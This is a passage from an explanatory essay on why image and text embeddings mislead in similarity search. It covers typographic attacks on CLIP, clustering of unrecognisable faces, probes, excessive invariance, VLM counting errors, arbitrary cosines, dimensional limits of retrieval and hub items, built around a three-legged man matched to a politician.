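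How much the writing in an image matters depends on the encoder. *SCAM* (2025) compares many encoders on real photographs that contain misleading words. The words cut the accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models from 99.14 to 40.14 percent. With the words present, models with the same network design but different training data scored between 57.62 and 74.94 percent, and three SigLIP models scored between 84 and 88 percent. SigLIP differs from CLIP in both its loss and its data, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. But the problem is still widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites an average accuracy drop of 26 percent across the 99 models in the SCAM test.

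Researchers have traced part of the effect to specific components. Many recent image encoders are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute a vector for each, plus an extra vector called the class token. A final linear map turns the class token into the embedding. Components called attention heads move information between these vectors, and earlier work described in *Not What You Asked For* found that some of them carry information about writing from the patches to the class token. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that intervening on such components makes object classification substantially more robust without retraining. Earlier defences, according to *Dyslexify* (2025), mostly involved further training of the model or of an added part.

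These interventions are better evidence of causation than the person units are, because the researchers changed a component and the classifications changed. The evidence for the Trump unit is mainly that its activation varies with what the picture shows.

### Faces that nobody can recognise

Unusual images can also end up close to one another. In *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) studied faces too blurred, dark or covered for anyone to identify. These images gathered in one place, away from the recognisable faces, even when they showed different people. The researchers had expected them to stay scattered, with each face drifting towards the boundary between its own identity and others as image quality fell.

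In one test, researchers took 10,000 images of faces and damaged 10 percent of them at random, with blur, lower resolution, rotation, distortion or an object covering part of the face. They then grouped the images by the distance between their embeddings, using an encoder trained mostly on recognisable faces. One cluster of unrecognisable faces was more than a hundred times larger than any other. Because the researchers chose 10 percent to make the damaged faces outnumber the pictures of any one person, the cluster's size matters less than the fact that the damaged faces grouped together. They found a similar cluster in WIDERFace, a collection of ordinary photographs in which the poor quality was not artificial.

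The cluster mixed blurred, dark and partly hidden faces, which did not all look alike. Over ten training runs, Deng and colleagues found that unrecognisable faces were about as close to one another as recognisable pictures of the same person are. They were about as far from recognisable faces as pictures of different people are from each other.

A simple model, invented for illustration, shows how this could happen. Suppose each face embedding is the sum of a common part of length 1 and an identity part of length s, scaled by the encoder to length 1. The identity parts of different people are at right angles to each other and to the common part. Two photographs of different people with the same s then have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + s²). If s is 3 for clear photographs, their similarity is 0.1. If damage reduces s to 0.1 in both photographs, their similarity rises to 0.99. A clear and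 a damaged photograph of the same person have a similarity of only 0.41, so the damaged photograph is much closer to a damaged photograph of a stranger than to the clear one of the same person.

Deng and colleagues don't establish why the cluster forms, but they suspect it has to do with the fine distinctions that face recognition requires, partly because they found similar clusters in systems that match pedestrians across cameras or search for clothing. In general image classification, by contrast, damaged pictures tend to group by type of damage, with blurred ones separate from dark ones. A clear photograph of a three-legged man differs from both cases because his suit, the lectern and the rest of the scene remain visible and can still bring the embedding closer to those of familiar pictures.

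The cluster causes errors because a system can mistake two blurred strangers for the same person. Deng and colleagues counted a pair as a non-match if either face was too close to the centre of the cluster. With the system set to wrongly accept one pair of strangers in 100,000, this reduced the share of genuine pairs it rejected from 45.4 to 18.9 percent. The system rejected fewer genuine pairs because it no longer needed such a strict threshold to keep blurred strangers apart.

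They also tried removing the shared feature directly. If c is the direction of the cluster's centre, with length one, and u is a face embedding, they subtracted the part of u that lies along c:

u′ = u − (u₁c₁ + … + uₙcₙ)c

In a test that averages several images of each person, this reduced the rate of wrongly rejected pairs from 11.4 to 6.4 percent at the same rate of false acceptances, without retraining the encoder.

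## Differences that the embedding does not register

An extra leg can fail to affect a match for two reasons. The embedding may not record the leg at all, so two photographs that differ only in the leg have the same embedding. Or the embedding may record the leg but change very little, as in the four-feature example, where the leg had a weight of 0.01. The politician is the nearest neighbour in both cases, but only the second can be repaired, because a program can find the information about the leg and give it more weight. In the first case, no later calculation on the embedding can recover that information.

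### Testing with a probe

Researchers usually investigate this with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on embeddings while leaving the encoder unchanged. They collect pictures with and without the property, train the probe on some of their embeddings and test it on the rest. The most common kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding z by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and answers "extra leg" if the total is positive:

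a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ + b > 0

With a weight of 0.01, the fourth number in the invented embedding is √0.01 = 0.1 for a photograph with an extra leg and 0 for one without. A probe can multiply this number by 100, ignore the others and set b to −5. The total is then 5 with the leg and −5 without it, so the probe classifies every photograph correctly, even though the leg adds only 0.01 to the squared distance. This works because a probe can weight each number to suit the task, whereas distance combines them in fixed proportions.

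A probe that does no better than guessing is harder to interpret. The embedding may lack the information, the probe may have had too few training examples, or the embedding may hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't use. Suppose two of the embedding's numbers are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for people with an extra leg, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for everyone else. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates the groups, but their product does, since it is 1 with the extra leg and −1 without it.

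A successful probe can also mislead. It may rely on something that accompanies the property, such as traces of editing in the pictures with extra legs. Even if the probe detects the property itself, the rest of the system may not use that information. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that probes can overstate how much a model's answers depend on an image, unless researchers also check what happens when they remove the image.

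### Changing a picture without changing the output

Much early research on fooling image networks focused on tiny changes that people can't see but that alter a network's answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for changes that are obvious to people but leave the output exactly the same. They called this failure excessive invariance.

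Researchers built a classifier, F, that can run backwards. It turns a picture into s, the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and n, a further set of numbers that it does not use to choose a category. Together, s and n contain everything needed to reconstruct the picture. The researchers took s from one picture and n from another, then computed the image F⁻¹(s, n). It looked like the second picture, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

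The network was a competent classifier. Its top answer was wrong 29.5 percent of the time, compared with 24.7 to 30.4 percent for four other networks. The researchers also produced the effect in ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards, by adjusting one image until its scores approximately matched those of another.

The scores had lost information that the network still held in other numbers, which the original classifier ignored. A new classifier that used only those ignored numbers was more accurate than the original. It therefore matters which of a network's numbers a program uses as the embedding.

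Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual classification loss. Their argument uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a picture x and its category y:

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

The last term is the information about the category that the ignored numbers would add once the scores are known. Training increases only I(y; s). If one easy feature is enough to predict the category, the last term is already zero, and the loss does not favor including anything else in the scores.

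To test this, they added a single pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, in a position that revealed which digit it was. A standard network made no errors in training, but without the pixel it misclassified 73.8 percent of the test digits. In another test, a background texture revealed the digit. When the researchers shuffled the textures, the error rate was 87.8 percent, even though the digits were as legible as before. Captions rarely depend on the number of legs, so training on them could have the same effect.

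The researchers then added a term to the loss that discourages category information in the ignored numbers. This reduced the reversible network's errors from 57.1 to 34.7 percent in the pixel test and from 73.7 to 60.0 percent in the texture test. Exchanging the ignored numbers between pictures now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was, so the category information had largely gone from them. A probe on those numbers also performed poorly, though that result alone could have meant only that the information was hard to read.

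### Metamers

Metamers are inputs that differ physically but have the same effect on a system. For example, two different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks that process images and sounds.

They began with a photograph and recorded its activations, the numbers it produced at one layer of a network. They then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a random noise image to bring its activations at that layer closer to the photograph's, without changing the network's weights. They kept the result only if the two images' activations matched much better than those of randomly chosen pairs of images, and if the network put both images in the same category.

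People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did worse on metamers from later layers for all ten standard image networks in the main tests. At the last layers their accuracy was close to chance (about 6 percent), and many of the images looked like noise. Recognition also declined for networks that had learned without labels and for two networks for recognising spoken words.

Some of this invariance seems to be specific to each network. The metamers that people found hard to recognise were generally also hard for other networks to recognise, so the task alone doesn't explain which differences the first network did not register.

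In a network that passes information only forwards, inputs with identical activations at one layer also have identical activations at every later layer. But the matches Feather and colleagues found were very close rather than exact, so the small differences could still have carried some information. They also started from noise and found strange images that a network treats like a photograph of a dog, which doesn't show that it would treat two ordinary photographs of different things alike.

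### Photographs with nearly the same CLIP embedding

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched existing image collections for such collisions. They compared CLIP with DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3 that, like DINOv3, learned without captions. They called two photographs a CLIP-blind pair if their cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. For embeddings of length one, these limits correspond to squared distances of 0.1 and 0.8.

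The researchers examined the pairs by eye and wrote 300 questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7 percent correctly. The researchers also tested vision-language models, which pass an encoder's output to a language model that writes an answer. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25 percent, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

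The researchers searched for these pairs, so the pairs don't show how common collisions are. A cosine of 0.95 means the two embeddings are close but not identical, so CLIP's embedding may still encode the difference.

Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine types, including counting, orientation and colour. They then tested ten encoders on matching each picture with its description, using 15 pairs of each type. An OpenAI CLIP model got 19.3 percent of the pairs right, and the best encoder got 39.3 percent. On counting, CLIP scored 20 percent and SigLIP scored highest, at 40 percent. One encoder had nearly twelve times as many parameters as CLIP but scored only 33.3 percent overall. With 15 pairs per type, a single pair changes a counting score by 6.7 points, so small differences between these scores are unreliable. The results may not apply to later encoders such as SigLIP 2.

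Two vision-language models that use CLIP tended to do badly on the same types of difference as CLIP itself, with correlations above 0.7. This suggests the encoder limits the whole system, but a correlation across nine types is weak evidence, and some differences may be hard for both the encoder and the language model. By contrast, *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) found that in three models that use CLIP, the encoder's output contained information the language model could readily use, and the language model could largely make up for weaker visual features.

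### Animals with an extra leg

The closest published test to the case of the three-legged person uses animals. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 91 familiar animals and add one leg to each. The final set, which they checked by hand, had 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They asked five leading vision-language models how many legs each animal had.

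On average the models were right 2.12 percent of the time, and 94.14 percent of their answers gave the normal number. They had scored 100 percent on a set of unaltered pictures from several parts of the study. On the altered animals, the newer GPT-5 scored 4.76 percent and Grok-4 scored 2.56 percent. People who saw an altered picture for two seconds were right 93.75 percent of the time. Moondream-2B, a small model that counts by marking the position of each object, scored 74.36 percent, so the task doesn't require a large model.

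More recent models also make this kind of error. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture was normal and the other showed something with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6 percent on the normal pictures to 49.5 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9 to 47.5 percent. In about 77 percent of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number.

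The pictures and questions differ, so the rise from 2 to 50 percent is not evidence of progress. The main *CounterCount* test offered four possible answers, but the average was almost as high, at 46.8 percent, when models had to supply the number themselves. Alzahrani and colleagues also included pictures with parts removed, and the models seemed to overlook missing parts more easily than extra ones. They gave the usual number for 64 to 67 percent of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36 percent of pictures with parts added.

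### Expectations in the language model

These errors may arise after the image has been encoded. A language model learns from text in which dogs have four legs, so once the system has recognised a dog, it can answer "four" even if the encoder's output indicates five.

Vo and colleagues checked this with linear probes in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, which combines a SigLIP encoder with a language model. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, and as a comparison they drew simple images of four or five rectangles. For each stage of the model, they averaged the vectors and trained a probe to tell four from five:

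| Source of the answer | Animal legs, % correct | Rectangles, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26 | 99.42 |
| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91.24 | 98.41 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08 | 100.00 |
| The full model's own answer | 49.71 | 65.52 |

The full model answered "four" for the five-legged animals 99.43 percent of the time. A probe could still distinguish the two kinds of picture at the last layer, so most of the information that separates them seems to have reached the end of the model without affecting the answer.

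Expectations about animals may explain only part of the problem, because the full model was also far less accurate than the probes on drawings of rectangles, and nobody expects a drawing to contain four rectangles rather than five. The rest may be a more general difficulty in using visual information. The animal probe may also have had an unfair advantage, because making a five-legged animal involved an extra editing step, which could have left traces that the probe used instead of the leg count.

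Other experiments suggest that models give the usual count because they recognise the subject. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, which made almost no difference, so the picture alone was enough for recognition. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures were altered also raised it by 4.3 points on average, and letting four of them reason before answering added 3.8 points. Attention weights, which control how much each region of the picture contributes, were lower for the counted parts when a model wrongly gave the usual number. Increasing those weights reduced the bias.

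Training can also help. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that two versions of Qwen2.5-VL initially got none of Vo's altered animals right. After training on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, the better of the two got 34.6 percent right. The improvement didn't carry over to other objects, and the training may have changed more than how the models use information they already had.

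*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) adds evidence that language models can improve visual information as well as neglect it. Probes on the language model's best internal representations outperformed probes on the encoder's output in all six visual tasks, which included separating objects from their surroundings and matching points across images. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models repeat the usual answer when an optical illusion has changed. It lists several possible causes besides language, including low image resolution and visual features that are hard to separate.

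An image search that compares embeddings doesn't need a language model to write an answer, so a model's wrong leg count can't by itself explain the politician match. The probe results are more relevant. If they reflect the legs rather than the image editing, the SigLIP encoder represents an extra leg in animals, and a similar failure in image search would more likely occur because the leg changes the distance between embeddings only slightly. Vo and colleagues didn't measure that change, and their results may not extend to people.

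### The word "not" in text embeddings

Text encoders provide a clearer case of information that is present but has little influence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, a sentence encoder. Two long sentences about research funding, identical except that one says the money "may be available" and the other "may very well be available", have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98, even though it reversed that sentence's meaning.

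This is only one pair of sentences, and because they are long, a single word has less effect on the embedding. But other encoders share SONAR's problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose text encoders fail a simple test of whether they place a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to its negation.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines how the word "not" is represented in models that, like CLIP, have separate encoders for images and text. The researchers subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The difference was 31 percent as long as an embedding and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. The encoder therefore responds to "not" fairly consistently.

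If both embeddings have length one, a difference of 0.31 still leaves them very similar:

cos = 1 − 0.31²/2 ≈ 0.95

A search for "not a dog" may therefore return almost the same pictures as a search for "dog". But the direction of the difference contains some useful information about images. When the researchers ranked pictures by it, they scored 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 would mean that every picture without the concept ranked above every picture with it.

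Encoders that compare text with sounds have the same weakness. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that negating a sound in a description changed the embedding from one encoder, WAVE-7B, only 12% as much as replacing the sound with another. When two descriptions mentioned the same sounds but negated different ones, their embeddings still had a similarity of 0.90. The embedding mostly records which sounds a description mentions, and only weakly records which of them should be absent.

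### When ignoring a difference is a fault

One could object that recognition depends on ignoring differences, since a system has to recognise a chair from many angles and a word in many voices. On this view, nobody should expect an encoder to preserve every detail.

Invariance is a defect only when it discards a difference that matters for the task at hand. Jacobsen and colleagues call a change to an input a nuisance if a person would give the same answer afterwards, and semantic if the answer would change. Whether a change is nuisance or semantic therefore depends on the question being asked. An extra leg is a nuisance for an archivist looking for speeches, but semantic for a doctor looking for unusual anatomy.

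Training for one kind of invariance can make this fault worse. A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), reports that classifiers trained to resist small, misleading changes were more likely than ordinary ones to ignore changes that altered the correct answer. They had been trained to disregard every change below a certain size, including some that alter the correct answer.

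Designers of a general-purpose encoder can't foresee every question users will ask. In novelty detection, discarding a difference can contribute to feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs receive the embeddings of familiar ones. If the encoder keeps a difference but gives it little weight, users can increase the weight later. In the four-feature example, multiplying the fourth number by 30 raises the leg's weight from 0.01 to 9, enough to change the nearest neighbour. In a real embedding, this would also amplify anything else that affects the same number. If the encoder had recorded 0 with or without the leg, only a different encoder or more training would help.

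## What a similarity score, a rank and a threshold each mean

A program can report the politician match as a score (the two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.8), a rank (the politician is the nearest neighbour in the gallery) or a decision (the similarity is high enough to declare a match). All three can mislead. The score may depend on arbitrary scaling, the nearest neighbour may still be far away, and a threshold that works well for comparing two photographs can produce mostly false matches in a search through a million.

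### A cosine that training leaves open

Steck and colleagues showed that a cosine can be arbitrary by studying recommender systems. Their models learn an embedding for each user and each item, such as a film. The model predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings:

u · v = u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ

Training compares these predictions with what users chose, so it fixes the dot products between users and items but not the cosine between two items. If we multiply the first number of every item by 3 and divide the first number of every user by 3, the two factors cancel and no prediction changes. The table shows two items and one user before and after such changes:

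| Version | Item A | Item B | User | Predictions for A and B | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First number of each item tripled | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Second number of each item tripled | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

All three versions make the same predictions for every user, but the items look unrelated in the original, similar in the second row and nearly opposite in the third. More data about what users choose therefore can't show which version is right.

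Regularisation can determine which version the model learns. It adds a term to the loss that penalises large numbers, which helps stop a model from fitting chance details of its training data. Steck and colleagues compared two common forms. One penalises the product of the two matrices the model learns. Rescaling doesn't change that product, so all three versions in the table remain equally good. In the extreme case where each embedding has as many numbers as there are items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

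The other form adds up the squares of the numbers on the user side and on the item side. Suppose a second user has the embedding (2, −1), which gives predictions of 1 for A and 3 for B. The squares of all the numbers in the original version then add up to 14. Tripling the first number of each item raises the total to about 22.9, but multiplying it by √2 lowers the total to 12, the smallest possible for these four predictions. The cosine of the two items is then 1/3. (In practice this penalty would also shrink the predictions a little.)

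The penalty therefore gives a unique cosine, but its value depends on who the users are. If there were two users, one who liked only the first item and one who liked only the second, equally strongly, the same penalty would give a cosine of 0. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosine is the best measure of how alike the items are. They also cite earlier work in which models trained with the first penalty, which leaves the cosine arbitrary, predicted new data more accurately, so engineers may have good reason to use it.

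To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items. Each item belonged to one of five clusters, and users chose items according to which clusters they preferred, so the researchers knew which items should be similar. They trained models with embeddings of 50 numbers and plotted the cosines between items. Three reasonable rescalings of the first model produced very different plots, and the second model produced yet another. The researchers compared the plots by eye and didn't measure how well each one recovered the clusters. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

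### Training on embeddings of length one

CLIP and many face encoders divide each embedding by its length during training. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that this removes the freedom to rescale, because stretching the embeddings would change their lengths. On this view, Steck and colleagues found a mismatch between the training loss and the similarity measure, not a fault in cosine itself. Dividing by length after training is too late to remove that freedom, because it leaves cosines unchanged. The items (3, 1) and (3, −1), for example, have a cosine of 0.8 both before and after the division.

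However, Bouhsine's proof has a gap. It assumes that a stretch in one direction must change some item's length, but a squeeze in the other direction can offset the stretch. For example, the items (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have length one and a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first numbers by √1.5 and their second numbers by √0.5 keeps both lengths at one but raises the cosine to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

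A third item at (1, 0) would close the gap, because its length would rise to about 1.22. In general, stretching the axes of an *n*-number embedding must change some item's length once there are *n* items whose squared coordinates are linearly independent. Ruling out all linear changes except rotations and reflections can take n(n + 1)/2 suitable items, or 131,328 for an embedding of 512 numbers. CLIP's training set is far larger, so this gap probably has little practical importance.

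A more serious limit is that CLIP's loss uses only the cosines between images and texts. Suppose the third number of every text embedding is 0, and two photographs both have the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8). If we change the second photograph's embedding to (0.6, 0, −0.8), it still has length one and the same cosine with every text, so the loss doesn't change. But the cosine between the two photographs falls from 1 to 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

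This example requires the texts to leave a direction entirely unused, which may not happen in a real encoder. But training will constrain a direction only weakly if the texts barely use it. Bouhsine calls CLIP safe from the rescaling problem, which is probably right for linear rescaling, but that doesn't mean training has determined how similar two photographs should be.

### The same network with different neighbours

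Some systems take their embeddings from an inner layer of a classifier, where nothing fixes the lengths. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that one can apply any invertible matrix D to such a layer without changing what the network does. If the layer produces the vector h and the next layer multiplies it by W, one can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹:

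(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

Cain tested this on a small image classifier by stretching some directions of the layer up to 20 times as much as others. The classifier's answers stayed the same, but about 37 percent of inputs had a different nearest neighbour. In a network for handwritten digits, a similar change altered the cosine between two inputs by 0.13 on average.

Cain also compared each digit's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The number of neighbours on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.72. Two lists of ten give that value when they share about 8.4 items, because together they then contain 11.6 different items, and 8.4/11.6 is 0.72. So only about 16 percent of the neighbours changed, not the roughly 28 percent that Cain concludes.

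Cain inserted these transformations deliberately, so two ordinary training runs might not differ this much. But the experiments show that we can't judge from a network's accuracy whether its cosines are meaningful.

One response is to choose a standard scale by whitening the embeddings, which means rotating and rescaling them until they vary equally in every direction. In the digits network, variance ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 across directions before whitening and was about 1 in every direction afterwards.

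In the four-feature example, whitening could make the three-legged man match the other three-legged person instead of the politician. Suppose half of all photographs show a suit, half a lectern and half an edited look, independently of one another, while one in 10,000 shows an extra leg. After whitening, a difference in any of the three common features adds 4 to the squared distance, and a difference in the leg adds about 10,000, even if the leg's original weight was only 0.01. The three-legged man is then at a squared distance of about 10,000 from the politician and 12 from the other three-legged person. But whitening amplifies every direction in which the data vary little, and in a real encoder some of those directions may contain mostly noise.

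### Which groupings fit in an embedding

The number of dimensions in an embedding, which is how many numbers it contains, limits which groups of items a search can return together. Suppose that, in two dimensions, four photographs lie around a circle in this order: a three-legged man, a politician, a person with three arms and a bather. The two photographs nearest to any query are always next to each other, so a search for two results can return the three-legged man with the politician, but never with the person with three arms. In three dimensions, the photographs can lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where every pair is the nearest two for some query.

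Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, give a general bound. Suppose a gallery has n items, and for every set of k items there is a query that ranks those k above all the others. Suppose also that the lowest score in the set exceeds the highest score outside it by at least 2γ, and that all embeddings have length one. If C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, the number of dimensions d must satisfy:

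C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

The proof is a packing argument. Queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. These balls all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them.

With γ = 0.1, returning every pair from a gallery of 100 takes at least 4 dimensions, and returning every set of 100 from a gallery of a million takes at least 425. Real encoders may need more, so Weller and colleagues also tested the best case, in which a program adjusts the query and gallery embeddings directly, without an encoder. For each number of dimensions, they enlarged the gallery until the program could no longer find embeddings that returned every pair. A curve fitted to the results suggests that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for about 4 million items, and 4,096 for about 250 million.

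The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the required gap between scores. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, prove that if any gap is enough, however small, then 2k + 1 dimensions suffice for cosine similarity, whatever the size of the gallery. For k = 1, two dimensions are enough. If 1,000 items are spaced evenly around a circle, a query that points straight at one of them ranks it first, but the next item's cosine is 0.99998, so a very small disturbance could change the result.

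Adding dimensions can't widen the gap indefinitely. In a later version of their paper, Wang and colleagues show that for large galleries the gap can't exceed about 1/√k. In Weller's bound, γ = 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, but for sets of 100 (k = 100) the largest possible gap is about 0.1. The figure of 425 dimensions is therefore correct as a lower bound but misleading, because no number of dimensions would be enough.

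Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that the number of dimensions needed for gaps close to the largest possible grows only in proportion to k log(n/k), so doubling the gallery adds few dimensions. They also found, in direct tests like Weller's, that training with a loss that treats each pair separately, as SigLIP's does, produced working embeddings in far fewer dimensions than the kind of loss Weller and colleagues used. The fitted curve therefore partly measures how well one training method works.

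### Why encoders fall short of the limit

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT from simple sentences about what people like. The gallery has 50,000 short texts, each about one person, and the 1,000 queries ask who likes a particular thing. Each query has exactly two right answers. All the answers come from the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them.

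Leading encoders struggled to place even 20 percent of the right answers among their first 100 results. With a gallery of only the 46 people, the best encoder placed less than 60 percent of the right answers in its first two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 texts and the queries together, answered every query correctly. Keyword search scored close to perfect on the full test, but on the small version its score fell by 89 percent when the researchers replaced the words in the texts with synonyms.

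Encoders with longer embeddings did better, but the number of dimensions alone can't explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 people, and the encoders had up to 4,096. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated failures of the gallery embeddings from failures of the query encoder. For each query, they kept the gallery embeddings fixed and looked for the query embedding that would rank the right answers highest. On nearly all of 20 data sets, these query embeddings found at least 95 percent of the right answers. Trained encoders rarely found more than 50 percent, and often found less than 25 percent. The gallery embeddings could support good searches,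 but the encoders put the queries in the wrong places.

More training on the same task didn't fix this. On LIMIT, a large encoder learned the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8 percent of the right answers to new ones, even though training had included every person who could be an answer. On a set of difficult reasoning questions, the same encoder found 98.2 percent of the answers in training but only 24.5 percent when tested afterwards. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that a different training method might do better. They also prove that, for one artificial task, any method that uses only averages of its training data would need an impractical number of steps. A method that uses individual examples solves the same task quickly, so the proof doesn't show that good searches are unattainable.

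Encoders also have trouble with unfamiliar subjects. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes a comparison on 18 data sets in which encoders beat keyword search on text like their training data but did worse on subjects far from it.

Some systems keep several embeddings for each text, usually one per token, and compare them part by part. In a test by Wikum and colleagues, such a system found 99.8 percent of the right answers to new queries on LIMIT. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some patterns of right answers, the size of a single embedding must grow exponentially, while a set of several embeddings can stay much smaller. An image search could similarly keep a separate embedding for each region of a photograph, so that a single vector would not have to represent the third leg along with the lectern and the suit.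 This would help only if the encoder represented the leg.

Given these results, a shortage of dimensions is unlikely to explain the politician match. An embedding of several hundred numbers has room to place a few unusual bodies together, but the encoder must also learn to put a new photograph near them, and caption training doesn't directly reward that.

### A nearest neighbour can be far away

A rank gives the order of the gallery items but not how far apart their scores are. If the politician's similarity to the three-legged man is 0.31 and the next photograph's is 0.30, the politician ranks first, just as he would if the scores were 0.95 and 0.30. A small change to the picture could reverse the order in the first case but not in the second.

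The best score also tends to rise as the gallery grows, even if none of the added pictures is relevant. If embeddings have 128 numbers and point in random directions, the highest cosine between a new input and any of 1,000 gallery pictures is typically about 0.28. With a million pictures, it is about 0.41. Real embeddings aren't random, but a larger gallery still gives a search more chances to find a coincidental match. A program that returns only the best match should therefore also report its score and the gallery's size.

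Some gallery items may never rank first. Suppose a program ranks by dot product and the gallery contains items at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (0.5, 0). The last item can't outscore the other four for any query (q₁, q₂), because their highest score is always |q₁| + |q₂| and its score is 0.5q₁. If all embeddings have length one, every item can rank first, because a query with the same embedding as an item scores highest with that item (unless another item shares the embedding). But an item may still never rank first in practice if no real photograph has an embedding close enough to its own.

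### Hubs

The opposite problem is a hub, a gallery item that is the nearest neighbour of unusually many inputs. If 10,000 inputs each have one nearest neighbour in a gallery of 1,000 items, the average item is the nearest neighbour of ten inputs, but a hub might be the nearest neighbour of several hundred.

More dimensions leave more room for hubs. If two points share a nearest neighbour, they can't be closer to each other than either is to that neighbour, so they must be at least 60 degrees apart as seen from it. This means that at most 2 points can share a nearest neighbour on a line, 6 in a plane, 12 in three-dimensional space and 196,560 in 24 dimensions.

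That shows only that hubs are possible. A random model shows why they occur. Let each embedding consist of 10,000 independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance from an input u to a gallery item g is:

‖u − g‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖g‖² − 2(u · g)

The first term is the same for every gallery item, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The last term depends on the pair and has a standard deviation of about 200. The middle term, ‖g‖², depends only on the gallery item and has a standard deviation of about 141. An item with an unusually small ‖g‖² is therefore closer than average to every input.

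In a gallery of 1,000, one item will probably have a ‖g‖² about three standard deviations, or 424, below the average. That advantage is more than twice the typical variation between pairs. I estimate from the normal distributions involved that this item would be the nearest neighbour of about 4 percent of inputs, compared with 0.1 percent for the average item.

Dividing embeddings by their length makes ‖g‖² equal for all items, but hubs can still arise if the embeddings share a common direction. Suppose a typical input has a cosine of 0.71 with that direction, and the rest of its embedding is unrelated to the gallery. A gallery picture whose cosine with the common direction is 0.6 then has a similarity to the input of about 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.42. A more generic picture, with a cosine of 0.9, has a similarity of about 0.64, and it has this advantage with almost every input.

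The politician's photograph could be a hub of this kind. If so, it would be the closest match to the three-legged man for much the same reason that it is the closest match to many other pictures, and the match would tell us little about how the encoder represents unusual bodies. To check, one can run many unrelated photographs through the same search and count how often the politician's photograph comes first.

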